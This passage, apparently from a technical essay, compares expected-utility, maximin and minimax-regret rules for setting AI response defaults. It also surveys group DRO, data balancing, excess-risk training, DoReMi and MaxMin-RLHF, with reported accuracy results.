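Refusing has the lowest average loss, at 0.3125. If the controller must always take the same action, asking minimises the largest regret, at 0.40. If it can randomise, it minimises the largest expected regret, at 0.30, by refusing with probability 4/7, helping with probability 3/7 and never asking. It would then forge documents when asked to with probability 3/7, and turn away someone arranging a meeting with probability 4/7.

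A lottery would also make replies harder to anticipate, and predictability is one of OpenAI's reasons for having defaults. Someone who distrusted the first answer could send the question again and get a different one. Language models already vary their wording, and a developer could reasonably let the length of a recipe vary too. But for medical answers or requests that might cause harm, the small reduction in expected regret doesn't justify giving people with the same question different standards of help by chance.

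### A response that nobody receives

The main objection to minimax regret is *menu dependence*, which means that the choice between two responses can depend on a third that the developer doesn't choose. Suppose the team considers adding a purely soothing reply that leaves out the results. Its utility is 0 for clinicians and other adults and 10 for anxious people, so it raises the best utility available to anxious people from 5 to 10.

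| Response | Clinicians | Other adults | Anxious people | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plain | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Brief | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Soothing | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

If the developer must choose one response, the rule now selects Brief instead of Plain, even though nobody receives the soothing reply. The other two rules' choices don't change, because Full still has the highest average and Brief still has the highest minimum.

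The original table has a milder form of the same problem. Without Brief, Full and Plain tie with a largest regret of 3, so Plain wins outright only because Brief is on the list.

Randomising doesn't solve the problem. If the soothing reply were worth 10 to anxious people, an optimal lottery would use it, so it would no longer be an unchosen option. But if it were worth 6 to them, adding it would change the best policy from a mixture of Full and Plain to Plain alone, even though the soothing reply would still go unused.

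The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He felt that the presence of an undesirable strategy "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies", a condition usually called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In one version, an option that someone would reject from a short list should not become their choice when the list grows, but Brief did.

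### What the axioms allow

The mathematician John Milnor had already compared the rules by their axioms in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, treated the chooser as playing against nature, with no probabilities for nature's moves. Puppe and Schlag build on a version that Milnor published in 1954. They list six conditions that maximin and minimax regret both satisfy, which for a default would mean roughly the following:

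- **Ordering.** The developer can rank all the responses on a given list, without cycles.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the groups or the responses changes nothing.
- **Domination.** A response that is better for every group ranks higher.
- **Continuity.** A ranking that holds as utilities approach some value also holds when they reach it.
- **Column duplication.** Adding a second group with exactly the same utilities as an existing one changes nothing.
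- **Convexity.** Mixing two equally good responses is at least as good as giving either one.

Column duplication rules out giving each listed group an equal prior. With three groups, a developer using equal priors would choose Full, which averages 6 against 5.67 for Plain. If the developer listed anxious men and anxious women separately, with the same utilities, Full would average 4.5 and Plain 5, so the choice would switch to Plain even though nobody's utility had changed.

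The two worst-case rules differ on two further conditions. Puppe and Schlag prove that these conditions single out each rule when the groups' possible utilities overlap enough.

| Change to the problem | Maximin's ranking stays the same | Minimax regret's ranking stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a response to the list | Always | If every group already has a response at least as good |
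| The developer combines every response with the same unavoidable risk | If the risk is equally good for every group | Always |

To illustrate the second condition, suppose an older system that the developer can't change answers half of all messages, and the developer controls the other half. The older system's replies are worth 10 to anxious people and 0 to clinicians and other adults. Averaged over both halves, the lowest utility is 4 if the developer chooses Full, 3.5 for Plain and 2 for Brief, so maximin switches from Brief to Full. Minimax regret still selects Plain, because the older system's replies add the same amount to a group's utility whichever option the developer chooses.

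Which behaviour is better depends on why the developer adopted a worst-case rule. If the reason was caution, a risk that nobody can avoid seems irrelevant. If the reason was to help the worst-off, the developer should take account of the older system, because it already serves anxious people well and other users now have the stronger claim.

The expected-utility rule always satisfies both conditions in the table, but it violates symmetry because it treats a group with 60% of senders differently from one with 10%. Symmetry is attractive when the chooser knows nothing about how likely each state is. A developer with a decent estimate of each group's share has good reason to reject it, and without symmetry the axioms no longer lead to either worst-case rule.

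In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) found that none of the commonly used rules satisfies a list of eight desirable properties, but that an iterated version of minimax regret does, though only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

### Is menu dependence a defect?

The first row of the axioms table shows that minimax regret's menu dependence has limits. A new response can change the ranking only if it is better for some group than everything already on the list. The soothing reply is better for anxious people, who would get 10 from it. Before the team thought of it, Plain seemed to leave them 2 points short of their best, and now it leaves them 7 points short. Someone who thinks people can fairly complain about what they could have had would call the new response relevant.

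But the trade-off between Plain and Brief hasn't changed. Brief still gives each anxious person 2 more points than Plain does, and everyone else 3 fewer. If that was a bad trade before, it is hard to see why discovering a reply that the developer has decided not to use should make it a good one.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff only reported a feeling and never argued that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. On Manski's view, people making a decision want to choose well from the options they have, and their choice need not be consistent with what they would have chosen from a different list. He regards minimax regret as one of several reasonable ways to choose among undominated options.

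To show that inconsistency can be harmless, Manski describes a farmer with three identical fields. The first can grow corn or soy, the second can grow soy or lie fallow, and the third can grow corn or lie fallow. In one state of the world, corn earns 2 per field and soy loses 1. In the other, soy earns 2 and corn loses 1. Fallow land earns nothing. The farmer can plant corn in the first field and soy in the second, and leave the third fallow. These choices look like a cycle of preferences, with corn preferred to soy, soy to fallow, and fallow to corn. Yet the plan earns 1 in either state, while every undominated plan without a cycle earns nothing or loses money in one of the states. Both maximin and minimax regret allow this plan.

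Manski's defence works best for a decision made once. Developers revise a default repeatedly, and the list of candidates changes each time. A team could test the soothing reply and reject it, but still move from Plain to Brief because it was on the list. If the next team left that reply off, the default would go back to Plain, although users and their needs hadn't changed. Developers would have used both lists, so users would experience the inconsistency.

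Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, interprets menu dependence as a sign of *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty that the chooser doesn't express as a single set of probabilities. An expected-utility chooser with a fixed prior never lets an unchosen option affect the ranking of the others, so someone who does shows that they have no such prior. Menu dependence can then be defended as a result of lack of knowledge, but this defence is weaker for a developer who has measured the shares of user types, and who therefore has a prior but has decided not to rely on it.

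Menu dependence also gives influence to whoever writes the list. A team member who wanted Brief could get it chosen by proposing a response that was wonderful for anxious people and useless for everyone else. Fixing the list before calculating any regrets would help. The fairest list would contain every response the assistant could give, but then the developer would have to find the best possible response for each group, which is much harder than comparing three drafts.

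### One unknown person

Computer scientists have mostly used regret for a slightly different problem, in which a system serves one person whose utility function it doesn't know. In the version Hyafil and Boutilier describe, the system can ask the user questions, and each answer shrinks the set of possible utility functions. In the blood-test example, learning that the sender wasn't a clinician would reduce Plain's largest regret from 3 to 2. Learning that the sender wasn't anxious would make Full the best choice, with no regret.

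Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) compared minimising the largest regret with maximin in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. They wanted to help Los Angeles officials choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. Their method asks an official to choose between pairs of policies, then recommends one. It picks questions that lead to a recommendation with a good guarantee, however the official answers.

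Using randomly generated data, Vayanos and colleagues built one version to maximise the worst-case utility and another to minimise the worst-case regret. They normalised each measure and averaged it over different numbers of questions.

| Version | Worst-case utility (higher is better) | Worst-case regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.53 |

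Each version did better on the measure it was built for, and the differences were modest. The two measures use different scales, so we can't tell from the table whether reducing regret by 0.05 justifies losing 0.09 of utility. Minimising regret also took more computation. Vayanos and colleagues prove that merely evaluating a set of questions by worst-case regret is NP-hard, even with only two policies to recommend, so no known method is fast in every case.

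These results apply only partly to a default, because all the user types it serves exist, so the developer can't reduce one group's regret by learning that the group doesn't exist.

### Small groups and the average

How much can the average conceal? Li and Shen prove a general relation for cases that the system can't tell apart. If the developer can randomise, then

smallest share × lowest achievable largest regret ≤ lowest achievable average regret ≤ lowest achievable largest regret

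In the blood-test example, the smallest share is 0.1, the lowest achievable largest regret is 2.5, and the lowest achievable average regret is 0.5, so the relation becomes 0.25 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The first inequality holds because a group's contribution to the average is its share of senders multiplied by its regret. If the average regret is 0.5, a group with 10% of senders can have a regret of at most 5, the level anxious people have under Full, but a group with 1% could have a regret of 50. A low average therefore ensures low regret for every group only if no group is very small. Li and Shen note that a rare case can add little to the average yet make it impossible to keep everyone's regret within a set limit.

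The average regret also measures what the developer loses by not knowing who is asking. Li and Shen calculated this for SmolLM2, a small open model, using scores from two human raters. When the controller had only two on/off signals instead of the full situation, the lowest achievable average loss rose by between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. No choice of rule could remove this increase, because the controller lacked the necessary information.

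### Trusting the prior a little

A developer who finds a single prior too confident and the least favourable prior too far-fetched can use a set of plausible priors. The developer calculates each response's average regret under every prior in the set, notes the highest average, and chooses the response whose highest average is lowest. Halpern and Leung point out that this is the expected-utility rule if the set contains one prior, and minimax regret if it contains all of them.

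Suppose the developer is sure that anxious people make up between 5% and 20% of senders, and that there are two other adults for every clinician. Across that range, the highest average regret is 1.0 for Full, 1.7 for Plain and 4.4 for Brief, so the developer chooses Full. The developer would choose Plain only if the range extended above 5/14, the share at which Plain's average utility overtakes Full's. Using a set of priors protects the developer from being wrong about the shares, but it doesn't protect a group that everyone agrees is small.

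An agent that uses a set of priors can also be slow to learn. In Halpern and Leung's cupcake example, if a passer-by reports that the first 990 of the 1,000 cupcakes are intact, ten breakages become much less likely than one. But if the robot only updates each hypothesis separately, it keeps both and doesn't record that ten breakages are now much less plausible.

Their solution gives each prior a weight and multiplies its average regret by that weight. New evidence reduces the weights of priors that predicted it poorly. Suppose the developer starts with two priors, 10% anxious people and 50%, each with a weight of 1. The highest average regret is 2.5 for Full and 1.8 for Plain, so the developer chooses Plain. The developer then surveys ten senders and finds one anxious person. That result had a probability of 39% under the first prior and 1% under the second, so the second prior's weight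 falls to about 0.025. Full's highest weighted regret drops to 0.5 and Plain's only to 1.7, so the developer switches to Full. With enough data from a stable population, the method approaches the expected-utility rule.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) takes a different middle course in capture-the-flag games where one team doesn't know where the other has hidden its flag. A strategy based on the usual hiding places can fail if the opponents change their habits, while preparing for the worst possible payoff means concentrating on the hardest location, however unlikely it is. Aggarwal and How instead minimise the largest regret over a set of locations that together are very likely to include the real one. They let the probabilities shift in any way among the common locations but assume that rare ones stay rare. In their experiments, this produced much better worst-case results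 than relying on a single prior.

That is sensible protection against an opponent who exploits fixed expectations, and it could suit a developer who expects the mix of ordinary users to change after launch. But it is a bad way to protect a small vulnerable group. In the blood-test example, a confidence level of 90% would require the set to include only clinicians and other adults. The developer would leave out anxious people and choose Full, with a calculated largest regret of 0. At 95%, the set would have to include anxious people, and the developer would choose Plain again.

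## Does raising accuracy for the worst-served group lower it for others?

In the blood-test example, a reply that suits anxious people better always suits clinicians worse, because both groups send the same message and need different answers. But a model can also serve a group badly when needs don't conflict, for example because it has seen too few examples from that group or relies on a clue that doesn't work for them. Developers can often fix those problems with little or no loss of accuracy for other groups.

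Most of the evidence comes from *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can count its mistakes for each group.

### Why a model serves some groups worse

Raising accuracy for one group lowers it for another when their right answers conflict and the model can't tell who is reading. Suppose one group finds a comment offensive and another finds it harmless. If the model flags the comment with probability p, it is right for the first group with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. Finding out who is reading would help, but more data or a larger model wouldn't.

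A group may be served worst because the model was trained on too little data from it. A model trained on 50 examples from one group and 5,000 from another will usually make more mistakes on the first. Collecting more examples from the first group can reduce those mistakes without lowering accuracy for the second.

A model that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds may learn the shortcut of looking for water in the background, which works for most photos but fails for a duck on a lawn. Learning to recognise the bird itself fixes this with almost no loss of accuracy on other photos. But when a photo is too blurred to show the bird, the background is the best clue available. The same image then has different right answers for different groups, so raising accuracy for one group lowers it for another.

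A group may appear worst served because more of its labels are wrong. If 30% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model will appear only 70% accurate for that group. Correcting the labels doesn't lower accuracy for anyone, whereas training harder on the uncorrected labels mostly teaches the model the mistakes.

Only conflicting answers force a trade-off, though a model that is too small can create one by being unable to represent what both groups need. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why this matters less for large models. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

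expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is disagreement among the labels, bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is the extra error from learning from one limited set of examples. Small models have a lot of bias, so reducing one group's error can raise another's. Large image classifiers have very little bias because they fit their training data almost perfectly, and most image datasets keep only one label per image, so no disagreement shows up as noise. The gap between groups then comes almost entirely from variance. More varied data usually reduces variance, and can do so for every group at once.

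### How group DRO works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so large groups have the most influence. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

choose θ to minimise max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g. An equivalent way to write the maximum is as a weighted average, with weights q_g that add up to 1 and make the average as high as possible:

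choose θ to minimise max_q Σ_g q_g × L_g(θ)

The two are equal because the highest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The second form leads to a practical algorithm, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed for neural networks:

1. Start with a weight for each group.
2. Measure the model's loss on some examples from each group.
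3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the weighted loss fastest.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. With η set to 1, one update changes the weights to 18%, 22% and 60%. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would change the weights to 7%, 11% and 82%. Researchers use a much smaller η, such as 0.01 or 0.1, so the weights move gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version of this method, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

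The algorithm amounts to a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the group weights to maximise the loss and the other chooses the model to minimise it. If loss in the blood-test example is 10 minus utility, the game's equilibrium pairs the maximin lottery from the previous section with its least favourable prior. Group DRO therefore applies maximin to training, with loss in place of utility.

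Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, averaging the models produced during training gives a worst-group loss that approaches the lowest possible. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. A developer also can't always get the same result by choosing group weights and keeping them fixed. In one example with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

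### Birds, faces and sentences

The 2019 experiments used three datasets. In each, a shortcut worked for most examples and failed for a small group:

- **Waterbirds** consists of photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** consists of photos of celebrities, and the model has to say whether their hair is blond. Blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training photos.
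- **MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs the second sentence contains one and still follows.

Each of these groups combines a right answer with some other feature of the input. The groups in the bird dataset and CelebA are sets of photos, such as CelebA's photos of blond men, rather than kinds of user. The experiments test whether a model can stop relying on a shortcut, so they don't show whether people with conflicting needs can share one default.

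The table gives accuracy on new examples, after the researchers had tuned both methods.

| Dataset | Average: ordinary training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary training | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The groups that gained are tiny. In 10,000 celebrity photos with the same mix as the training data, about 85 would show blond men. Group DRO would get roughly 35 more of those right than ordinary training would, but it would make roughly 235 more mistakes on the other photos, so someone who counts every mistake equally would prefer ordinary training.

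Group DRO produced these gains only with strong *regularisation*, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. With standard settings, the models trained by both methods classified nearly every training example correctly, including the rarest. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so changing the groups' weights made almost no difference. On new photos, both methods' models classified 41.1% of the worst group in CelebA correctly.

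Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large parameter values by a factor of 1,000 for CelebA. The model could no longer fit every training example, so the weights determined which ones it fitted. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracies of 88.3% and 25.0% respectively.

Small groups needed one more correction, because a model's accuracy falls further between training and testing for groups with fewer examples. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C at 2, that adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while the average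 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Raising C to 4 overcorrected, improving accuracy for the small groups but lowering it for the large ones.

The gains can also fade if training lasts too long. In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) show that group DRO helped the smallest bird group early in training, but the gap between small and large groups widened sharply after ten passes through the data.

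### Is a special algorithm necessary?

A developer could balance the data by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest, or by drawing from each group equally often. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both approaches with group DRO. They tried each method with 50 random combinations of settings and chose among the results by worst-group accuracy. Their fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its groups depend on whether a comment is labelled toxic and whether it mentions an identity such as Muslim, black or female.

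| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing equally from each group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding examples did slightly better on average, even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because negation words appear in only a small part of the data. Balancing the data by discarding examples throws away many useful ones to remove a minor shortcut, while group DRO can adjust gradually.

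Ordinary training also scored 79.7% on CelebA here, up from 47.8% in 2019, which suggests that tuning accounts for a good part of the difference between methods. Knowing the groups mattered most when choosing among finished models. When the researchers chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding examples. They didn't report average accuracy, so their results don't show how much accuracy the other groups lost.

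In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison, with 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. In the main tests the methods had no group labels, so group DRO could only treat each answer category as a group. It still raised mean worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 64.5%. The best method, which retrains only the last stage of the model on balanced data, reached 66.2%.

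Whether a method helped depended on the cause of the gap. The researchers split each model into an early part, which extracts features from the input, and a final part, which turns those features into an answer. They balanced the training of each part separately.

| Cause of the gap | Change in worst-group accuracy from balancing the early part | Change from balancing the final part |
|---|---|---|
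| A shortcut | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Few examples of one answer | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Few examples with some other feature | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| No training examples with that feature | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A model that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features too but gives them too little weight, in which case retraining its final part is enough. If the model has seen too few examples from a group to learn the features that matter for that group, reweighting can't supply them. Larger and more varied training image sets consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

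Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays could miss fewer sick patients in the worst-served group by flagging more patients as sick, but a larger share of those it flagged would then be healthy.

### When each group is one person

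In fairness research, minimax group fairness means making the highest group error as low as possible, and the groups are usually groups of people. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the smallest possible groups, individual reviewers. The researchers trained models to predict star ratings from the text of reviews and tested them on reviewers who were not in the training data. For the "10th percentile" reviewer in the table, the model is less accurate than it is for 90% of reviewers.

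| Dataset | Method | Average | 10th percentile | Worst reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ordinary training | 71.9% | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Amazon | Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% | 8.0% |
| Yelp | Ordinary training | 63.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Yelp | Group DRO | 59.2% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| IMDB | Ordinary training | 63.2% | 42.9% | 15.0% |
| IMDB | Group DRO | 61.0% | 42.0% | 10.8% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy on all three datasets and helped the worst-served reviewer only on Yelp. The Amazon test set has 75 reviews per person, so the difference between 12% and 8% is three reviews. On Yelp, with 100 reviews per person, the worst-served reviewer got nine more correct predictions, but the model made about 2,000 more mistakes overall.

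When each reviewer is a group and there are more than a thousand of them, the worst-served in training may be someone who writes sarcastically or posts fake reviews. Learning to predict that person's ratings does little for the worst-served new reviewer. Liu and colleagues had more success by ranking reviewers after each pass through the data and giving extra weight to many of the worst-served, with the weight declining slowly by rank. One version raised the worst reviewer's accuracy to 18.7% on Amazon and 25.0% on IMDB, with average accuracy of 70.1% and 62.0%. A developer with many small groups would do better to track the 10th percentile of accuracy than the minimum, because a handful of examples can't shift the 10th percentile.

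### Measured levelling down

Some fairness methods aim to make accuracy equal across groups rather than to raise the lowest accuracy, and the easiest way to equalise it may be to make the model worse for the better-served group. Suppose a model could be 95% accurate for one group and at most 90% for another. If accuracy must be equal, the best model is 90% accurate for both, so the first group loses accuracy and the second gains none. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that enforcing equality while otherwise maximising accuracy causes this levelling down, which critics of equality object to on moral grounds.

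Zietlow and colleagues found that many methods lowered accuracy for both men and women on CelebA. They compared each method with the same kind of model trained without it, and averaged the results over 13 features such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". One common measure of inequality is the gap between groups in the share of true cases that a model detects, such as the share of people wearing hats that it correctly identifies.

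| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 94.46% | 90.14% | 12.54 |
| Penalty on the detection gap | 94.42% | 87.86% | 3.77 |
| Adding synthetic photos to balance the data | 94.03% | 89.85% | 9.11 |
| Adding varied synthetic photos of everyone | 94.59% | 90.35% | 15.11 |

The penalty reduced the gap by more than two-thirds, but the worse-served group lost 2.3 points of accuracy. The researchers also tested a method called FairMixup with a different model. It more than halved the gap, but lowered accuracy from 93.85% to 90.42% for the better-served group and from 91.44% to 86.36% for the worse-served group. If a paper reported only average accuracy and the gap, either result would look like a successful trade of accuracy for fairness.

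Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to large models classifying their training photos almost perfectly. Accuracy is therefore nearly equal across groups in training, and the difference appears only on new photos, where the penalty has no direct effect. Making the model less accurate for every group does reduce the difference, because a model that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for all of them.

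The paper's own method, in the last row of the table, creates new photos by blending existing ones that share the feature in question. It improved accuracy slightly for both groups, as expected if the problem was a lack of varied data. But the share of true cases it detected in the worse-served group fell from 61.3% to 58.3%, so even this improvement depends on which measure is used.

The researchers found a clear trade-off when they defined four groups by gender and by the correct answer. Concentrating synthetic photos on the worst-served group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. When groups are defined by the answer, a model that answers "yes" more often becomes more accurate for the groups where "yes" is correct and less accurate for the rest. Much of the accuracy lost with group DRO on the bird and face datasets may have the same cause,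 because their groups also depend on the answer.

These experiments didn't include group DRO, whose objective doesn't reward lowering the better-served group's accuracy just to make the groups equal. It can lower that group's accuracy only as a side effect of helping another group, or when it fails to help any group.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies report that worst-group training also raised average accuracy. In both, the average gives each group equal weight regardless of size, which hides large losses.

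*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and divides them into six groups by race and by whether they do. The researchers changed the mix of education levels between training and testing, to imitate a model being used on a different population after launch. Their new method prepares for such changes by altering each training example in the direction that raises the loss most, with a penalty for altering it too far, and then applying group DRO. The last row below adds their figures for the worst group and the spread between groups.

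| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six groups | 54.7% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Worst-served group | 8.2% | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Best-served group | 99.7% | 81.8% | 80.6% |

The new method is more accurate than group DRO for the worst-served group, although the results varied by several points between runs. Both methods lowered accuracy by at least 18 points for the group that ordinary training served best. The ordinarily trained model probably predicted a low income for almost everyone, which is right for about three-quarters of the people in the data. If so, ordinary training served most people better, even though the two methods raised the average accuracy across the six groups by at least 15 points.

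In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) added a requirement of *differential privacy*, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether any one person's data was used. The usual way to meet this requirement is to cap each example's influence on the model and add random noise. The cap conflicts with group DRO, which needs to give examples from struggling groups more influence. Their method draws more examples from those groups and adjusts the cap to keep the privacy guarantee the same.

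| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary private training | Worst group: new method | Average of groups: ordinary private training | Average of groups: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with few 8s | 20.4% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| CelebA (predicting gender) | 16.7% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 75.9% |
| Bank fraud | 0.9% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

On the bank data, the four groups combine age with whether the application was fraudulent. Ordinary private training labelled almost every application as honest. Under the new method, both fraud groups have an accuracy of at least 46.3% and the four groups average 57.8%, so the two honest groups average at most 69.3%. The model therefore wrongly flags at least 30% of honest applications, averaged over the two age groups. Banks receive far more honest applications than fraudulent ones, so the total number of mistakes would almost certainly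 rise.

The digits are an easier case because the right answers don't conflict and the only problem was a shortage of 8s. Even so, if 8 was the digit with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training, average accuracy on the other nine fell from 92% to at most 87.5%. Reweighting divides a fixed amount of data and training between groups, and differential privacy also sets a fixed limit on what the model can learn from any one person. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues could have raised accuracy on 8s without lowering it on the other digits by adding more 8s, but developers often can't get more data.

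### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

Group DRO can't distinguish a group that the model serves badly from one that is hard to predict. Suppose a model estimates how many minutes people will spend reading an answer. Clinicians average 4 minutes and vary little, with a variance of 1. Anxious people average 6 and vary a lot, with a variance of 10. The model can't tell them apart, so it gives a single estimate x, and its expected squared errors are

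clinicians: (x − 4)² + 1

anxious people: (x − 6)² + 10

For any estimate between 4 and 6, anxious people have the higher loss, so group DRO chooses 6. Their loss is then 10, the lowest possible, but the clinicians' loss is 5 when it could have been 1. Nearly all the loss that made group DRO prioritise anxious people came from variation that no estimate could remove.

Excess-risk methods subtract each group's achievable loss first:

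choose θ to minimise max_g [L_g(θ) − lowest achievable L_g]

In the example, this gives an estimate of 5, which leaves each group exactly 1 above its minimum. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) develops this approach for a model that may face many different populations after training. The quantity in brackets is regret, measured in loss instead of utility. A developer can use the group DRO algorithm almost unchanged, multiplying each weight by e^(η × excess loss) instead of e^(η × loss). In the blood-test example, the equilibrium would move from the maximin lottery to the minimax-regret one.

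Group DRO and excess-risk training agree if every group has the same achievable loss, just as maximin and minimax regret do. Excess-risk training works better when some groups have noisier labels or less predictable outcomes. Phan and colleagues describe how a few wrongly labelled examples can raise a whole group's loss, so that group DRO keeps giving the group extra weight to no benefit. An excess-risk method gives such a group no extra weight if the achievable loss is estimated correctly.

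It is hard to know what loss is achievable. A developer can train a separate model for each group and measure its loss, but a large model could memorise 56 waterbirds and make a loss of zero look possible. Measuring the loss on new examples avoids that error, but a separate model may do badly on them because it had only 56 examples to learn from. Its high loss would then look unavoidable, and training would neglect a group that more data could have helped.

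DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of text on which to train a language model, is the best-known use of excess loss at scale. Its groups are sources of text, such as encyclopedia articles, books and computer code. Some sources are inherently less predictable than others, so group DRO on the raw loss would concentrate on those. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proceed in three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix of text.
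2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's and counting negative amounts as zero. Record the average weight of each source during training.
3. Use those averages as the mix for a much larger model, and train it in the ordinary way.

Researchers used small models of 280 million parameters to choose the mix of training data for a model of 8 billion. The large model predicted text from every source better than a model trained on the default mix, including sources that made up less of the new mix than of the default. Its average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the default model's accuracy after 2.6 times fewer training steps. Prediction could improve for every source because different kinds of text have a lot in common, so training on one improves prediction of others.

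DoReMi compares a model's loss on each source of text with the loss an ordinary small model reached, which may be well above the best achievable. This works for finding text that merits more training, but it would be a poor way to protect a group that ordinary training serves badly. A reference model that relied on water in the background to recognise waterbirds would have a high loss on waterbirds on land. A second model that made the same mistakes would have no excess loss on those images, so the algorithm would not give them more weight.

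## What happens when language models are trained by the two worst-case rules?

Researchers have trained language models by both worst-case rules, and the group that ordinary training served worst usually gained. The evidence is weaker than it is for classifiers. A photo of a bird has one right label, but a question about a blood test has no single right reply, so researchers must estimate how each group would score a reply. Most of them also simulated the users.

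### Maximin with one reward model per group

The best-known method comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A developer who uses it needn't know which group each annotator belongs to, but must know which choices came from the same person and decide how many groups to look for. Training then works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
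3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that each reward model gives to the language model's current replies.
5. Adjust the language model to raise the lowest of those averages, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and return to step 4.

In the blood-test example, the updates would push the model towards Brief while anxious people had the lowest average, and back towards longer answers once clinicians and other adults did.

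Step 4 compares reward levels between groups, which choice data don't reveal, so the group that training protects may not be the worst-off.

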